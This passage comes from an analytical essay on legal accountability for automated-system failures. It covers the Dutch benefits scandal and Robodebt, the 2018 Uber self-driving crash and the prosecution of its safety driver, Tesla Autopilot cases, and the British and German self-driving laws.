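Critics in both countries reply that the people at the top knew enough to be liable, however many others were involved. As early as 2013 or 2014, Dutch officials recognised that their methods would hurt people acting in good faith. Internal documents mention an "80/20" split, in which the approach would be justified in 80% of cases and innocent people would suffer in the rest. A manager who accepts those odds knows that he will harm some innocent families, even if he doesn't know which ones, and that looks a lot like recklessness. The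 prosecutors considered the split and found it insufficient, because it showed awareness of harm and not an intention to exceed legal powers.

It is harder to believe that the officials thought they were acting lawfully after March 2017, when the Council of State ruled that the authority's usual way of stopping payments did not comply with the law. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, also advised that the authority had acted wrongly in the best-known group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Omtzigt points to a December 2019 note to Snel that listed at least 21 ways the benefits office was breaking the law. The note is weaker evidence about earlier years, since it shows only what officials had worked out by then. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that, after parliament's inquiry had finished, a member of the inquiry said it had not received everything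 and spoke of signs of a cover-up.

Omtzigt argues that the *Pikmeer* ruling does not protect an official who personally committed an offence, and that only a criminal investigation could have shown whether anyone had. He is right that the prosecutors concluded much about officials' motives without opening an investigation. Still, an investigation might not have led to charges under the *Otapan* test, because an official can know that a practice is unlawful and sincerely think that it serves the public by stopping fraud.

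In Australia, the documents show that officials knew of the legal problem earlier. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and Withnell knew of his colleagues' objections when he misled them, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why an obvious legal problem had disappeared from the proposal, a finding he rejected. The anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to the departments' shortcomings, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Both conclusions can be correct, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

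The economist John Quiggin argues in *The case for abolishing the NACC* (2026), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, that the commission's law, as the commission interprets it, gives it little or no capacity to act against politicians and senior public servants. The Robodebt findings partly contradict this, because Wilson was a deputy department head. But she and Withnell had left their posts years earlier, and a finding of corruption carries no sentence or fine.

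## Arizona: the safety driver who was convicted

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving test car and take over if it made a mistake. On 18 March 2018 the car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By contrast, no Dutch or Australian official is known to have a criminal conviction for running the benefit schemes.

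Vasquez was in a different position from a detective with a list of faces, because the software drove the car without her input. But she was the human reviewer and could override the software at any moment by touching the brake or the steering wheel. She had a few seconds to do so.

### The last six seconds

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and it was travelling at about 44 mph.

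| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changed this to "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
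| 1.5 | It went back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, with a collision imminent, and held off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded as the software began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect them.

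The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to deal with real ones. It also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and if that could not prevent a crash completely, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at Uber's own limit from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact to

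√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph.

This is a best case, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests by Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

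Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres from the spot where it hit Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the car allowed, at about 9 metres per second squared, would have needed

19.7 × 1.5 + 19.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 51 metres.

When Vasquez looked up, she had about 18 metres left, too little to avoid the crash even if she had reacted instantly. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same piece of road.

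### Why prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber, so it asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide whether to bring charges. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons.

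Arizona generally holds a company responsible for a felony only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it, which was likely one obstacle to prosecuting Uber. The state also had no approval process for self-driving tests that Uber could have violated. However, Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and urge them to put a second person back in each car. Such a warning could help prove recklessness, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular executive read it and ignored a serious risk of death. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety management.

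A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. As charged, the offense carried four to eight years in prison. She pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In Arizona, a person is criminally negligent if she fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that Vasquez knew she was putting anyone in danger.

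In July 2023 she accepted a plea deal for the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and made her liable for the victims' economic losses. It left the offence "undesignated", so the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. The probation was due to end in July 2026, and no final classification has been reported.

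Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which is a more serious level of fault than the negligence in the original charge. Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to a worse state of mind in return for a much lighter penalty and a conviction that did not make her legally responsible for the death. Plea deals often produce such mismatches, so her conviction is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided about her state of mind.

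### What made a conviction possible

Vasquez was a private employee and had no immunity like that of Dutch officials who carry out state policy. Because Herzberg died, prosecutors could also charge Vasquez based on negligence, which they usually can't do to a detective who carelessly jails the wrong man. A careless driver who kills someone can face prison even if she believed the road was clear.

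The evidence was unusually good. One camera recorded Vasquez's face, others recorded the road, and the car logged every change in the software's classification. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the Uber tablet on the dashboard, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone had been streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the drive. In Detroit, by contrast, nobody could show how an investigator chose Porcha Woodruff from 73 faces.

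The video made the street look much darker than it was. Tempe's police chief at first said it would have been difficult for anyone to avoid Herzberg, who seemed to come out of the shadows. Police who repeated the drive at the same time of night could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, and they later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

Finally, Vasquez was alone in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had used two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, or at least told Vasquez to put her phone away. After a crash, the two might also have blamed each other, a small version of the problem of many hands. Uber's decision therefore made the crash more likely and made it easier to pick out one person to prosecute.

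### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the crash to introduce the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term compares the human operator to the part of a car that folds up in a collision, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than the people inside the car.

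One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft suddenly had to fly one in confusing conditions.

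Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but it suggests a useful test for a prosecution. Convicting an operator for something she could not realistically control is unfair, even if her contract clearly made her responsible.

Vasquez only partly passes that test. She had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she only had to look through the windscreen, not interpret instruments, and she could take over instantly. Uber had forbidden drivers to use their phones, and had fired nine people for doing so in the year before the crash. KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* quotes a press release in which Maricopa County's chief prosecutor, Allister Adel, said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to operate the vehicle safely. On this view of the case, the simplest one,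 Vasquez neglected her only task.

Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that Adel's office was using the wrong comparison. They said the grand jury should have compared her with a reasonable person monitoring a self-driving car, not with an ordinary driver. The difference could matter a great deal because people are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer, a problem called automation complacency. Vasquez had driven the route in self-driving mode more than 70 times. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" and that Uber had not done enough about it. In 2013, Google stopped a similar experiment with its own employees within weeks, after finding that they typed on their phones and even slept while the car drove.

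Visual Expert, a website on human perception in legal cases, argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by still naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contradiction is weaker than the site claims, because her inattention can have caused the crash even if it was predictable. *Arizona State Law Journal*'s *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking.

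Complacency excuses a driver whose mind wanders more than one who watches a television programme. Vasquez's lawyers denied that she was watching the show, and said at the time of her plea that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. That would make her conduct less selfish, but she still spent a third of the drive not watching the road. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether this was a gross deviation, but one could reasonably have found that it was, even for someone monitoring a self-driving car.

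The crumple zone better describes what happened to Uber. The company paid Herzberg's husband and daughter an undisclosed settlement, reportedly in the low millions, ten days after the crash, and later settled with her parents and son. A month after Polk's letter, Uber's self-driving division received a $1 billion investment. An Uber technical manager had told the police that the company was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". The failures were also fixable. In Uber's simulation, a version of the software from six months later recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but only she faced a criminal charge.

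### Two Tesla drivers and a jury that divided the blame

The criminal law treated a Tesla driver in California much like Vasquez. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. It was probably the first US felony case against a driver using a widely available system of this kind. Riad pleaded no contest, which leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation.

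A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and it cannot divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. A civil jury can, and one did in a Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

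McGee settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued at trial that he alone was to blame, since he was looking for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The claimants replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep their attention on the road, and had exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla's bill was

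0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and no appeal ruling has been reported.

| | Vasquez | Riad | McGee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Paid to monitor a test car | Driver of his own car | Driver of his own car |
| Deaths | One | Two | One |
| Result for the human | Three years' probation | Two years' probation | Private settlement, and 67% of the fault |
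| Result for the company | Private settlements, no charge | No charge | 33% of the fault, and about $243 million |

The Florida verdict weakens the idea that a human's obvious carelessness must excuse the company, though it does not prove that Uber would have lost a similar case. McGee's lapse was at least as clear as Vasquez's, yet the jury punished Tesla for building and selling a system that made such lapses more dangerous. The claimants could also use crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, which an expert they hired had recovered.

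American prosecutors have penalised at least one self-driving company, but for how it reported a crash, not for the crash itself. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Prosecutions of drivers since Riad's case have done little to clarify how closely a driver must supervise the software. In 2024 Philadelphia prosecutors charged a driver over two deaths that occurred while she was using Ford's BlueCruise, a system similar to Autopilot, but they also accused her of being drunk. No prosecution in 2026 seems to have tested the question with a sober driver.

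### Britain and Germany: moving the duty to a company

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to settle when the person in the driving seat is liable, before self-driving cars become common. If the government authorises a car as able to drive itself safely, that person becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. She cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, even if it speeds, runs a red light or kills a pedestrian. She must still be fit to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a set transition period, and she again has a driver's ordinary duties.

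Responsibility for how the car drives moves to a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which the Act calls an authorised self-driving entity. The company must keep the car up to a legal safety standard based on a careful and competent human driver. A regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding it, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. Under a 2018 law, an insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

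The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations. The government brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services to spring 2026, and plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers only authorised cars and she was testing one that was not ready for authorisation. A safety driver testing a car in Britain still has a driver's ordinary duties, since somebody must watch a system that is expected to fail. The employer could still share the blame, but the immunity itself would not stop a prosecutor from considering the safety driver first.

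For authorised cars, the Act deals with the moral crumple zone fairly well, because it stops the law from requiring constant attention that people cannot give. But it also means that nobody may be guilty of a crime after some deaths. If a company tells the regulator everything it knows and an honest design mistake in its software still kills someone, the likely result is compensation and perhaps a fine. Danaher would call this a retribution gap, though Parliament created it on purpose.

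German law has moved in the same direction. Since 2017, the driver of a highly automated car has been allowed to turn away from the road while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when it signals or when circumstances obviously require it. Since 2021, cars with no driver have been legal in approved areas. The manufacturer must show that the car is safe, and the owner must provide a "technical supervisor" who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch the car off. The owner is liable for damages even when not at fault, up to a legal limit.

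Germany does not convict companies of crimes, although it can impose administrative fines on them. To get a conviction over a death, a German prosecutor must therefore find an individual whose negligence caused it. An engineer's contribution may be hard to separate from that of many colleagues, while the technical supervisor is a named person with a written duty and a log of every alert. A supervisor responsible for several cars at once could be in much the same position as Vasquez, but with less chance of seeing the road.
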